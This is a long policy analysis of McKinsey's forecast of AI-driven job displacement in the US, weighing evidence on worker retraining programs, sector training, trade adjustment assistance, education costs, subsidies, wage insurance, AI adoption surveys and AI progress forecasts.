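Pooling many trials gives a clearer estimate. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarizes a 2026 review of 56 randomized US studies by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic. The company develops AI that may displace workers, so it has an interest in the debate over how to help them.

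Offering someone a place in a program raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The programs cost about $13,000 per person, and the government recovered more than half of this in taxes and lower benefit payments. Overall, the programs roughly broke even. Work Shift, a news site about education and employment, reported slightly smaller gains from the full review, about two points and $800.

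For every 100 people offered a training place, two or three more had a job than would have without the offer. If training had the same effect on all 11 million workers in McKinsey's forecast, it would put 220,000 to 330,000 more of them in work. This is only a rough guide, because the trials mostly involved young people and people with low incomes, who spent about six months training for jobs such as nursing aide or welder. The review also left out apprenticeships and community colleges, which are both part of McKinsey's proposals.

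Results vary widely around the average. An evaluation of Job Corps, a large federal program for young people, found essentially no effect, while a few programs raised earnings by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

### Programs built around one industry

The best results come from sector programs, which train people for particular jobs in an industry that is hiring locally. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examines four sets of randomized trials covering eight programs and 6,465 people. Most participants were Black or Hispanic, and nearly all had finished high school but had no college degree.

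The programs differ in length and format. Per Scholas, in New York, offered 15 weeks of training in information technology (IT). Project Quest, in San Antonio, supports students through one to three years of community college, mainly in health care. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often at a large company.

In the year after training, people offered a place earned 14 to 38 percent more than people turned away at random. These gains largely lasted, whereas gains from earlier training programs had usually faded. Year Up participants were still earning 34 percent more in the fifth year. In WorkAdvance, a trial of one program model at four organizations, the average gain was 14 percent in year two and 11 percent in years five to six. Two of the paper's four authors work at MDRC, the research organization that ran the WorkAdvance trial,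 but earnings records as well as surveys support the results.

Most of the increase in earnings came from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of participants working in the industries it trained them for. The programs also helped people overcome the credential barrier that McKinsey describes. At Per Scholas, 54 percent of the people offered a place in WorkAdvance had a relevant credential at follow-up, compared with 8 percent of the control group.

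### Why do some programs work better?

Sector programs screen their applicants. WorkAdvance applicants had to attend interviews and meet requirements such as passing a drug test. They also had to read and do math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or, at Per Scholas, have finished high school. Researchers assigned places at random only among people who had passed the screening, so it can't explain the measured gains. But it does limit whom the results apply to, because the same course might do little for someone who would have failed.

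Employers also help decide what the programs teach, and staff help graduates find jobs and stay in touch with them after they start work. Other services help students with problems that might make them drop out. Because the programs combine these features, the trials cannot show how much each one contributes.

Two of the WorkAdvance organizations began by placing people in jobs quickly and later put more emphasis on training first. Changes in their results suggest that the training contributes to the gains, which don't come only from selecting good applicants and introducing them to employers. Katz and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since other things may have changed over the same period.

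Experience doesn't fully explain success either. The same two organizations had to create essentially new programs for the trial, yet both raised earnings in the second year. St. Nick's Alliance had ten years of experience in vocational training but had little effect. Its courses lasted 5 to 12 weeks and prepared people for environmental cleanup jobs in New York. The industry, the course length or the program's quality could explain the weak result.

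Federal vouchers usually pay for simpler training. They cost about $500 million a year for 200,000 recipients. That is $2,500 each, less than a fifth of what the average program in the Anthropic review cost. In 2023 and 2024, less than 10 percent of WIOA training included paid training on the job, and 2 percent involved apprenticeships. Jacobs and Canedo found the best results among apprentices, though they don't claim that the training caused those results.

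### Lessons from workers who lost jobs to trade

Sector programs mostly serve people with low incomes, while many of the workers in McKinsey's forecast would be leaving an established occupation. Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer comparison. This federal program has provided training, income support, job-search help and relocation allowances to people who lost work because of imports or offshoring.

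Early evidence was discouraging. In an evaluation published in 2012, participants were still earning less than similar jobless workers four years after losing their jobs. Many had spent part of that time in training, when they could have been working.

A longer study, published by the economist Benjamin Hyman in 2018, found a better result. He compared about 300,000 displaced workers. Some of the federal investigators who decide which groups of workers qualify for help are more lenient than others, so whether a worker received help depended partly on luck. Over ten years, workers who qualified because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not qualify, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

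This estimate covers the whole package, so the income support may have been as important as the courses. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff find the evidence limited but think the approach is worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI. It gives them time to recover before a layoff leads to worse problems.

Deciding who qualifies would be difficult. An employer may adopt AI and lose customers in the same year that it cuts staff, and proving which of the two caused a particular clerk's layoff could take months. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organization that drew lessons for AI from earlier adjustment programs, recommends fast help without complex approval procedures. A state could do this by helping everyone who loses a job in a declining occupation, whatever the cause.

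### Can workers exposed to AI retrain?

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) covers people whose previous occupations included many tasks that AI could do. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks are prominent examples, so this group matches McKinsey's fairly well.

The researchers collected records of 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023, of which 108,215 had enough information on occupations and earnings to use. They paired each trainee with a similar person, from the same broad occupational group and year, who had received only help finding a job.

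Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter (nearly $5,900 a year) than their counterparts in the nine months after leaving the program. The gain was smaller, around $1,040 a quarter, for those who hoped to enter another highly exposed occupation. In a later version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues estimate that workers from exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed work.

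"Exposed" in this research means that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks. The smaller gain suggests that people leaving exposed jobs do better by training for less exposed work, such as nursing, than for another exposed job. It is not evidence against teaching AI fluency, because a worker can retrain for another exposed job, as when a cashier becomes an office clerk, without learning anything about AI.

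The gain of $5,900 a year is about six times the average in the randomized trials. Part of the difference is that Hyman and colleagues measured the gain for people who trained, whereas the trials averaged over everyone offered a place. Employers were also unusually short of workers in the years with the largest gains. But caseworkers decide who can train, and they may choose people based on motivation or circumstances that the records don't show. The main analysis also includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, although loosening this restriction barely changed the result.

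The matched records may also overstate the benefit of training, because the matching may not have removed all the differences between people who train and people who don't. Even before 2020, the records show a gain of about $4,000 a year for workers from exposed occupations, while the national experiment found no clear benefit from training under nearly the same programs. The groups and years differ, though, and the experiment was inconclusive.

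Jacobs and Canedy reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same government records because they look at outcomes for everyone who uses the system. Only about 5 percent of participants receive training. Of those with adequate records, 45 percent return to their old industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. The two studies are compatible, since training could help the few who get it while the system as a whole does little to move people out of declining work.

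Their sample covers about 23 million periods of participation. They score success from −1 to 1 by combining changes in pay with changes in how routine a person's work is, with 0 meaning no change. The median score was 0.01, and even that may be too favorable because it leaves out people who had no job afterward. How routine a job is indicates its exposure to older kinds of automation. Jacobs and Canedy point out that someone who moves into less routine work could become more exposed to AI.

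Older workers had less success with retraining, which may be a serious problem for McKinsey's proposals. A 55-year-old clerk has fewer years to benefit from a course than a 30-year-old, and may face employers who prefer younger applicants. The successful sector programs are also not designed for very skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to regain their previous income.

### Could the best programs serve millions?

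Under McKinsey's forecast, an average of 1.1 million people a year would have to change occupation, more than five times the number who now receive federal training vouchers. The United States has not retrained people at that rate before. The Manpower Development and Training Act, which President Kennedy signed in 1962, reached 1.9 million people over the next decade, according to Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*.

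Not everyone who loses a job would need a public program. About one in seven of McKinsey's transitioning workers has a direct pathway, and others have savings or skills that would help them adapt. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimated how well workers in 300 occupations could manage a job change. Of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI, 23.9 million had above-median capacity to do so. The other 10.8 million might have more trouble. McKinsey expects low-wage workers to face far more job moves than high-wage workers, so many of the people who most need help could be among these 10.8 million.

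The sector trials, by contrast, involved a few thousand people, including the control groups. *What Works at Scale?*, a review of recent trials, found that most job training programs with randomized evidence are small and concentrated in the most populous cities. A course that depends on several nearby hospitals hiring may be hard to reproduce in a rural county with only one hospital.

Attempts to copy successful sector programs have often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff point out that a provider can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand for skills. More funding wouldn't by itself make employers trust a provider they haven't worked with. Expansion would also make screening harder, because a program for millions would have to either accept people whom the successful programs turned away or leave them without help.

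Small trials can also overstate the benefits of retraining, because some trainees may get jobs that other applicants would have taken. If a program trains 50 people in a city with 200 openings for IT technicians, the trial's results would include the trainees' higher pay but not any loss to other applicants. With 1,000 trainees and the same 200 openings, most would not find the work they had trained for. Training could still increase total employment where employers have vacancies they can't fill, and McKinsey expects such vacancies in fields like health care.

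France more than doubled its number of apprentices in five years, to a million, with a large subsidy for each one. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser who described the French reforms in a paper covered by Work Shift, warns that governments may pay for training that would have happened anyway. She also recommends state incentives for employers to work with community colleges, which could help with backward design.

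Roodman and Massenkoff doubt that existing programs could handle large-scale displacement, but favor investing in the best ones now. They propose rapidly expanding a leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results rigorously. For McKinsey's purposes, office clerks over 40 would be a useful first group, since their occupations face the largest losses and the sector trials included few people like them.

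## Who would pay for workers to retrain?

Kutcher and Catlin regard lost wages as the cost that puts even short training programs out of reach. They write that someone with modest savings or a child to support can rationally turn down a move that would pay off handsomely over ten years, because it begins with months without wages.

Workers who would earn more after retraining could gain by borrowing to cover their living expenses while they train, but banks seldom make such loans because a skill can't serve as collateral. Economists call this a liquidity constraint. A dishwasher who earns $15 an hour and needs a month off work to train as a home health aide would give up about $2,600 in wages. If the new job paid $1 an hour more, the dishwasher would recover that in 15 months, but would still need money for rent during the training.

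### What workers say stops them

McKinsey asked Americans about these obstacles in August 2024, well before the new forecast. It surveyed 9,560 adults, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The skill gap is holding back the workforce*. McKinsey's *The upskilling imperative* reports that 44 percent of employed respondents were willing to change occupation. Among those who were also open to a new job, 45 percent said the main barrier was a lack of suitable experience, skills, credentials or education.

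About 42 percent of all respondents wanted more training or were already looking for it. Nearly half of this group said the time or the cost might stop them from finishing. The next two obstacles were access to financial support and lost wages.

Lost wages therefore ranked lower in the survey than in the commentary, where Kutcher and Catlin call them "the only currency that matters." But the answers overlap, because a cashier who reports having no time for a course may mean that they can't afford to work fewer shifts. About half of respondents aged 35 to 64 with household incomes above $100,000 also said time was a barrier, and this explanation fits them less well. They may simply be busy, in which case a subsidy would help little.

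Willingness to change occupation also falls with age, from 60 percent of the youngest respondents to about a third of those aged 55 to 64.

### How long would a degree take to pay for itself?

The administrative assistant who wants to become a project manager faces a much larger bill than the dishwasher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median annual pay in May 2024 at about $47,500 for secretaries and administrative assistants and $100,800 for project management specialists, a difference of $53,300 before tax. But the median project manager has years of experience, so a newcomer might start at, say, $75,000 and gain $27,500.

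Suppose the assistant needs a bachelor's degree and a professional certification. Tuition is $12,000 a year for full-time study, close to the average published price for state residents at public four-year colleges, and the certification costs $2,000. The table shows how many years the assistant would take to break even, counting from the start of the course.

| Route | Tuition and certification | Lost pay | Break-even at $100,800 | Break-even at $75,000 |
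|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, full time | $50,000 | $190,000 | 8.5 years | 12.7 years |
| Two years, full time, with half the credits already earned | $26,000 | $95,000 | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| Eight years, part time, keeping the present job | $50,000 | None | 8.9 years | 9.8 years |

On the first route, the assistant spends or gives up $240,000, almost four-fifths of it lost wages. Kutcher and Catlin write of investing "thousands of dollars and several years," which greatly understates the cost for anyone who has to stop working. After ten years, the assistant would be about $80,000 ahead at median pay. On a salary of $75,000, the assistant would still be $75,000 behind, so even someone with plenty of savings could reasonably refuse the move.

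Studying part time takes about as long to pay off but lets the assistant keep earning a salary. The job could disappear before the assistant graduates, though. An assistant who started in 2027 would graduate in 2035, after the forecast period ends.

With free tuition, students on the four-year route would break even about 0.9 years sooner at median pay and 1.7 years sooner at $75,000. For the part-time student, it would remove nearly the whole cost. Education subsidies are therefore best suited to people who can keep working while they study, but the people who most worry Kutcher and Catlin often can't do that.

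These sums leave out taxes, pay raises and interest on loans. They also assume that the assistant could otherwise keep earning $47,500. An assistant who has already lost the job and could earn only $35,000 elsewhere gives up less by studying and gains more afterward. For that person, the four-year route would break even after 6.9 years at a project manager's median pay. Training is therefore a better investment after a layoff, although a laid-off worker is less able to finance it.

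### Subsidies and tax breaks

Kutcher and Catlin suggest that governments subsidize education, give tax incentives to people who retrain and offer tax breaks to companies. The proposals don't specify amounts, eligibility rules or total cost, and small differences in design would matter a great deal. If 1.1 million people a year had to change occupation, each $10,000 of help per person would cost $11 billion a year. The forecast's full range of 6 million to 16 million workers in a decade would put the annual cost between $6 billion and $16 billion. Federal training vouchers now cost about $500 million.

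The US already has some version of each incentive. The main education subsidy is the Pell grant, which the federal government gives to low-income students. They don't have to repay it, and the most they can get is about $7,400 for a full academic year. An assistant on median pay with no children might receive little or nothing, and even the full grant would replace less than a sixth of the lost salary.

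Until recently, Pell grants couldn't pay for very short courses. A 2025 law extended them, starting in July 2026, to workforce programs that last at least eight weeks but less than 15 and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction. At least 70 percent of a program's students must finish, and at least 70 percent must find jobs. The grant is smaller than one for a full year of study.

This change could help a packager who needs a ten-week course in mechanical assembly. It does not help the dishwasher, because a month of instruction is too short to qualify. The new grants require 150 hours, twice the federal minimum of 75 for home health aides. A college could lengthen the course to make it eligible, but the student would then lose more wages.

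Tax incentives for individuals have a timing problem, because education credits don't help workers pay rent during a course. The Lifetime Learning Credit reduces a student's federal income tax by 20 percent of tuition and fees, up to $2,000 a year. It is nonrefundable, meaning it can't exceed the tax owed, so a single worker who gives up a salary to study full time may owe no income tax and get nothing. The American Opportunity Tax Credit, for the first four years of college, is partly refundable, but students usually receive the money after they file a return.

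Employers can pay up to $5,250 a year toward an employee's education without adding to the employee's taxable income. The 2025 law raises this limit with inflation after 2026. In the example, an assistant who studies part time owes $6,000 a year in tuition, so a willing employer could cover most of it tax-free. The assistant would save about $1,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes compared with receiving the same money as pay.

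Companies can already deduct the cost of retraining workers as a business expense. A new tax break would have to lead more companies to retrain workers without paying too much to those that already do. Suppose companies retrain 100,000 people a year and a $5,000 tax credit raises that to 120,000. The government would spend $600 million, or $30,000 for each additional person trained. If the credit applied only to training above a company's usual level, it would cost much less, but the company would have to prove what that level was. A company that expects trained workers to leave might respond to either version, since the credit would offset some of its loss when rivals hire the workers it trained.

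Private money may also help pay for retraining. RAISE US, a nonprofit led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, started in June to help workers train and change jobs. Two dozen major companies and philanthropies back it, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*.

### Income during training

These incentives do not usually replace lost wages, but unemployment insurance typically pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for as long as 26 weeks. The assistant in the example could collect at most about $11,900, or 6 percent of the pay lost during a four-year degree.

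To qualify, workers must also have lost their jobs through no fault of their own. An assistant who sees the forecast, resigns and enrolls in college would normally receive nothing. Unemployment insurance therefore rewards waiting to be laid off, even though the best time to retrain may be earlier. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that the designers of unemployment insurance meant it to cover temporary income losses and steady the economy in downturns, not to support workers through a structural change.

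Congress could extend unemployment benefits, but people would return to work somewhat more slowly. In a 2021 study, Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. A state could reduce this delay by limiting the extra weeks to people in training, which would turn the benefit into a training stipend.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports, paid an allowance that workers could collect while they retrained. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how the program changed over 60 years. Under the original 1962 law, workers could receive up to 75 percent of their former wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in free training. By 2009, people in training could receive the allowance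 for two and a half years.

Even with the stipend, participants in Benjamin Hyman's study of the program gave up roughly $10,000 of income while training, much less than they later gained. The 2012 evaluation estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, including lower earnings and the cost of services.

Part of the disagreement may come from timing. The evaluation covered four years, which is how long the assistant in the example would need to earn a degree. A study that ended on graduation day would show $240,000 in costs and no benefit. The evaluation also coincided with the Great Recession, and its comparison group may have differed from the participants in ways the data didn't show.

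The program's larger failure was that it reached so few people. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions for help they received in its first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and approvals reached nearly 700,000 in 1980. Then the Reagan administration became stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Many workers apparently thought the program no longer existed.

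Imports from China later eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs, by one estimate. Between 2004 and 2006 the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, but fewer than 50,000 of them entered training. Congress let it lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers who had already qualified. The Trump administration has proposed ending it.

### Pay after a move

Wage insurance helps people who find new work but earn less than before. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Suppose a clerk who had earned $47,500 a year took a job at $35,500. Half the $12,000 difference is $6,000 a year, so the clerk would reach the $10,000 limit before the end of the second year.

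Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the scheme by comparing displaced workers just above the age limit of 50 with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in most other respects, so a sharp difference in their outcomes probably comes from the insurance. According to Equitable Growth, they found that eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the two years after displacement, but the effect then faded to zero. Eligible workers earned a total of $18,000 more over four years.

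Wage insurance also brought the government more revenue than it cost, even before any savings on programs such as disability insurance. It did much better than the typical training program, which roughly breaks even once the benefits to workers are included. The fading effect on employment suggests that wage insurance mainly helps people return to work sooner and does less for those who would never have found a job. The comparison is most informative about people close to 50 who lost work to trade, and a 30-year-old cashier might respond differently.

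Wage insurance would be useful on McKinsey's winding pathways when the worker has the skills but has to accept lower pay. It would give the administrative assistant nothing for becoming a project manager, because that move brings a raise, and it would do little for the dishwasher, who has little pay to lose. It might discourage some clerks from training for a better job by making a worse one more acceptable. It could also be unfair, because two people doing the same work for the same wage would receive different amounts if one of them used to earn more.

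Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes federal wage insurance for workers above a certain age who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. It gives the example of a 56-year-old whose lost income retraining alone may not replace. Equitable Growth also considers wage insurance a better investment than training for older workers. For younger workers, it wants income support and training together, because either alone is unlikely to succeed. Officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance found that many workers took the payments without training. Making training a condition of payment only partly solved this, since some workers couldn't find a good course or didn't think one was worthwhile.

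### Should help depend on AI?

One reason to help everyone who loses a job is that proving AI caused a particular layoff would take time. Another, from The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, is that nobody knows in advance which workers AI will affect. A decade ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that no one should train as a radiologist because AI would take over the work. Radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have sent money to the wrong people.

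The same objection applies less strongly to choosing occupations from McKinsey's forecast, because a clerk would have to lose a job before receiving most kinds of help. As a compromise, Equitable Growth proposes better basic support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for people hit especially hard by a new kind of shock. Workers in designated high-risk occupations could qualify automatically, and some could get help before a layoff, which would suit the assistant who wants to start studying while the old job still exists.

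In November, Equitable Growth followed this analysis with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Kutcher and Catlin also want action before the losses arrive, but their incentives mostly lower the price of training. The approach Equitable Growth set out in March would go further by supporting people's incomes during the change and trying to prevent some of the displacement, both by favoring AI that assists workers and by giving employees more bargaining power.

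The Trade Act of 1974 created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation. Equitable Growth suggests that a similar fund could grow with the number of displaced workers, perhaps financed by taxes on those who profit most from AI. Third Way would also have the owners of technology companies and other capital pay. For a special tax, lawmakers would have to define profits from AI, which could be nearly as difficult as proving that AI caused a layoff. Ordinary taxes would avoid that problem but would put part of the cost on workers.

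In an older model, employers pay directly. In the 1960s, unions negotiated "automation funds" with companies to help workers whose jobs machines were replacing. Labor, management and outside experts ran the funds together. At the meatpacker Armour & Company, the fund's leaders learned from early difficulties to combine retraining with relocation help and to make better use of government programs. Such funds can act faster than Congress, but they depend on a union that can bargain for them, and far fewer private-sector workers now belong to unions.

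Some proposals include a budget, such as Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which gives both details and costs for protecting workers from disruption. McKinsey's proposed incentives would be easier to judge if it estimated how much tuition and lost pay a typical worker would face for each grade of pathway. McKinsey already has much of the information it would need, because its model matches occupations by skills, wages and credentials.

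## Would the proposals be enough if AI spreads faster than the report assumes?

Retraining, licensing reform and skills-based hiring can help displaced workers only if there are jobs for them to take. Ramírez and colleagues expect plenty of jobs, which is what they mean by "mobility, not scarcity." An earlier McKinsey briefing also predicted that there would be enough work, but only "barring extreme scenarios." Very fast adoption of AI could be one of those scenarios.

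### How wrong could the job forecast be?

The net gain of 5 million jobs is a small difference between two large estimates, 41 million jobs gained and 36 million lost. It would disappear if about 12 percent fewer jobs were gained than estimated, if automation removed 14 percent more, or if gains were 6.5 percent lower and losses 6.5 percent higher.

Losing the net gain wouldn't necessarily cause unemployment, because MGI expects fewer workers in 2035. If the workforce shrank by 3 million, there would be fewer jobs per worker than today only if the shortfall in new jobs exceeded 8 million, or about 20 percent. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November, even though the US lost 6,000 jobs that month. The economist Bill Adams told Carbonaro that the country needs fewer new jobs to maintain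 full employment because of aging and lower immigration.

Faster AI would affect the four factors behind the forecast differently. Aging is the most dependable, since older people will need care however quickly offices automate. Investment in data centers and infrastructure would probably increase, at least while construction lasted. The assumption that automation removes fewer jobs than hours is more vulnerable, because it depends on people still working alongside AI. If employers displaced about 43 percent of automated hours instead of roughly 38 percent, the net gain would disappear.

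The jobs that Ramírez and colleagues say "we cannot yet imagine" are the hardest to assess. If AI spreads faster, it would eliminate old jobs sooner but not necessarily create new occupations sooner, and it might also do some of the new work. The authors don't state in their summary how many of the 41 million jobs would be in these new occupations. If only one in eight were, the whole net gain would consist of jobs in occupations that don't exist yet.

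Recent job growth has also depended heavily on one sector. *Balancing act*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of 2025, found that gains and losses in major industries cancelled out. Healthcare and social assistance added 682,000 jobs while all other sectors combined lost 566,000, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A "Balancing Act" in Which One Sector Did All the Balancing* (2026). The net gain of 116,000 is far below the 500,000 a year that MGI's forecast implies. But the federal government cut 287,000 of its own jobs that year, and one year is a poor test of a ten-year forecast.

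### Why the range runs from 6 million to 16 million

MGI's range is wide because small changes in the pace of adoption, or in its effect on labor demand, can greatly affect how many people have to change occupation. If rising demand adds work worth 25,000 jobs to an occupation and automation removes work worth 30,000, then 5,000 people have to leave. If automation instead removes work worth 40,000 jobs, a third more, the number who have to leave triples to 15,000.

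Ramírez and colleagues don't mention uncertainty about job growth when they explain this range, so 16 million is probably not a worst case. If the 11 million changes happened in five years instead of ten, about 1.5 million workers a year would have to move between occupational groups, roughly twice the pandemic rate.

MGI's 2023 forecast, which Gioino compares with the new one, predicted less automation but more changes of occupation per year. Its 12 million changes, spread evenly over seven years, come to about 1.7 million a year, compared with 1.1 million in the new forecast. It had automation taking over about 30 percent of work hours, which means 400,000 changes for each percentage point. If the new forecast has automation taking over about 55 percent of hours, the figure is only 200,000.

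If the 2023 ratio still held, the new forecast would be about 22 million. This comparison is crude, because the two models may define changes differently and MGI may have good reasons to expect more people to stay in their occupations. Still, the new forecast seems to depend on that expectation at least as much as on how fast AI spreads.

### The case that the forecast is too slow

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

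Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent.

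They then extend recent trends in several ways. One method uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and another uses how much more productive staff say AI makes them. The simple methods mostly put the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" between July 2027 and mid-2028. At that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system could speed up progress toward AI that does other office work.

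AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Lifland and colleagues wrote the November update quickly and warn that it may contain modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

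But most other forecasters have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that several other commentators shortened their forecasts after METR's report, though many skeptics remain.

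If Lifland and colleagues are right, some of the jobs McKinsey recommends moving into could become as risky as the ones people are leaving. Management is one of the three main growth areas in MGI's forecast, and much of it is white-collar work. The move from administrative assistant to project manager looks feasible because the two jobs share many tasks. But if AI can do those tasks well enough to replace assistants, it can probably do much of the project manager's job too. High skill overlap with a shrinking occupation may therefore be a sign that a job is also at risk.

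Long courses would also become riskier. An assistant who started a four-year degree in 2027 would graduate in 2031, and AI might have changed the profession completely by then. The dishwasher would risk only a month of training to become a home health aide, and that work is physical. Fast AI progress is therefore a stronger argument against expensive degrees for office jobs than against short courses for care work.

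### The case for slow adoption

AI that can do a job doesn't replace a worker until an employer uses it in that worker's place. The McKinsey Global Institute argued in 2025 that adoption could take decades, and business surveys give this view some support.

The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI in any business function. The share using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Using averages of six surveys, Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that by October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

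If AI use kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, nearly every business would use it by late 2035, when MGI's forecast ends. But using AI is a much lower threshold than automating half of all work hours. A shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the answers had been similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

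*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. The same percentage cut across the US workforce would be about 1.1 million jobs.

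These surveys are good evidence that AI had displaced few people by early 2026, but weaker evidence about 2030, because the executives were predicting how they would use technology that has since improved. More capable AI could also help companies redesign their systems and procedures, removing some of the obstacles that have slowed adoption. MGI's ten-year horizon is reasonable if adoption continues at its recent pace, but probably too long if adoption accelerates as Lifland and colleagues expect.

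### People who are never hired

A company can shrink an occupation without laying anyone off. Suppose it employs 100 clerks, five leave each year, and it needs four fewer each year. It hires one replacement instead of five. The four people it would otherwise have hired don't appear in layoff figures, and they are not among MGI's 11 million transitioning workers, who must already have an occupation to leave.

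AI may already be spreading faster than McKinsey's report assumes. US white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and consider AI a possible cause.

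The size of such a gap depends on the trend chosen, and 1.5 million missing jobs don't mean 1.5 million unemployed people, because some people may have found other work, retired or stayed in college. Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, which could explain part of the later slowdown. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review from the Washington think tank Brookings, concludes that the evidence on AI's present effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

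White-collar hiring may also be recovering. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services led a rise in job openings in October, although the overall rate of hiring held steady. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs first reported for that month (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). The government has since revised earlier months' job growth downward.

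Some of McKinsey's proposals would help a person looking for a first job, including easier licensing, subsidized education and published earnings for each course. Training linked to local employers can also work well for young people, as Year Up's lasting gains suggest. Apprenticeships could help too, but Kutcher and Catlin propose them for existing workers.

Skills-based hiring could help people without degrees, but practical assessments often favor applicants who have done similar work. A new graduate would lose the advantage of a degree without experience to replace it. Tax credits do little for people with no taxable income.

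Internal redeployment could make things worse for outside applicants, because they can't get a vacancy that a company fills with a displaced clerk. A company that adopts MGI's recommended measures would therefore also need to track entry-level hiring.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), published in June, sorts possible responses into four types:

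- Brakes slow the automation of jobs without discouraging the use of AI in general. Illinois, for example, has barred AI from taking the place of community college faculty and mental health professionals.
- Steers influence the choices of workers and employers. A state could guide people toward nursing, or a government could favor suppliers that use AI to support their staff.
- Buffers reduce the harm from disruption. They include unemployment insurance, wage insurance and a right to retraining, which New Jersey lawmakers have proposed.
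- Shifts change the role of paid work or who shares in the wealth from AI, through measures such as a shorter work week or a public wealth fund.

McKinsey's report came out three months later, so Brookings doesn't classify its proposals, but most of them fit the framework fairly easily.

| McKinsey's proposal | Closest type |
|---|---|
| Retraining and education subsidies | Buffer |
| Courses designed for growing occupations, with published earnings | Steer for workers |
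| Skills-based hiring, easier licensing and stackable credentials | Steer for workers and employers |
| Tax breaks for companies, and tracking of how workers fare | Steer for employers |
| None | Brake |
| None | Shift |

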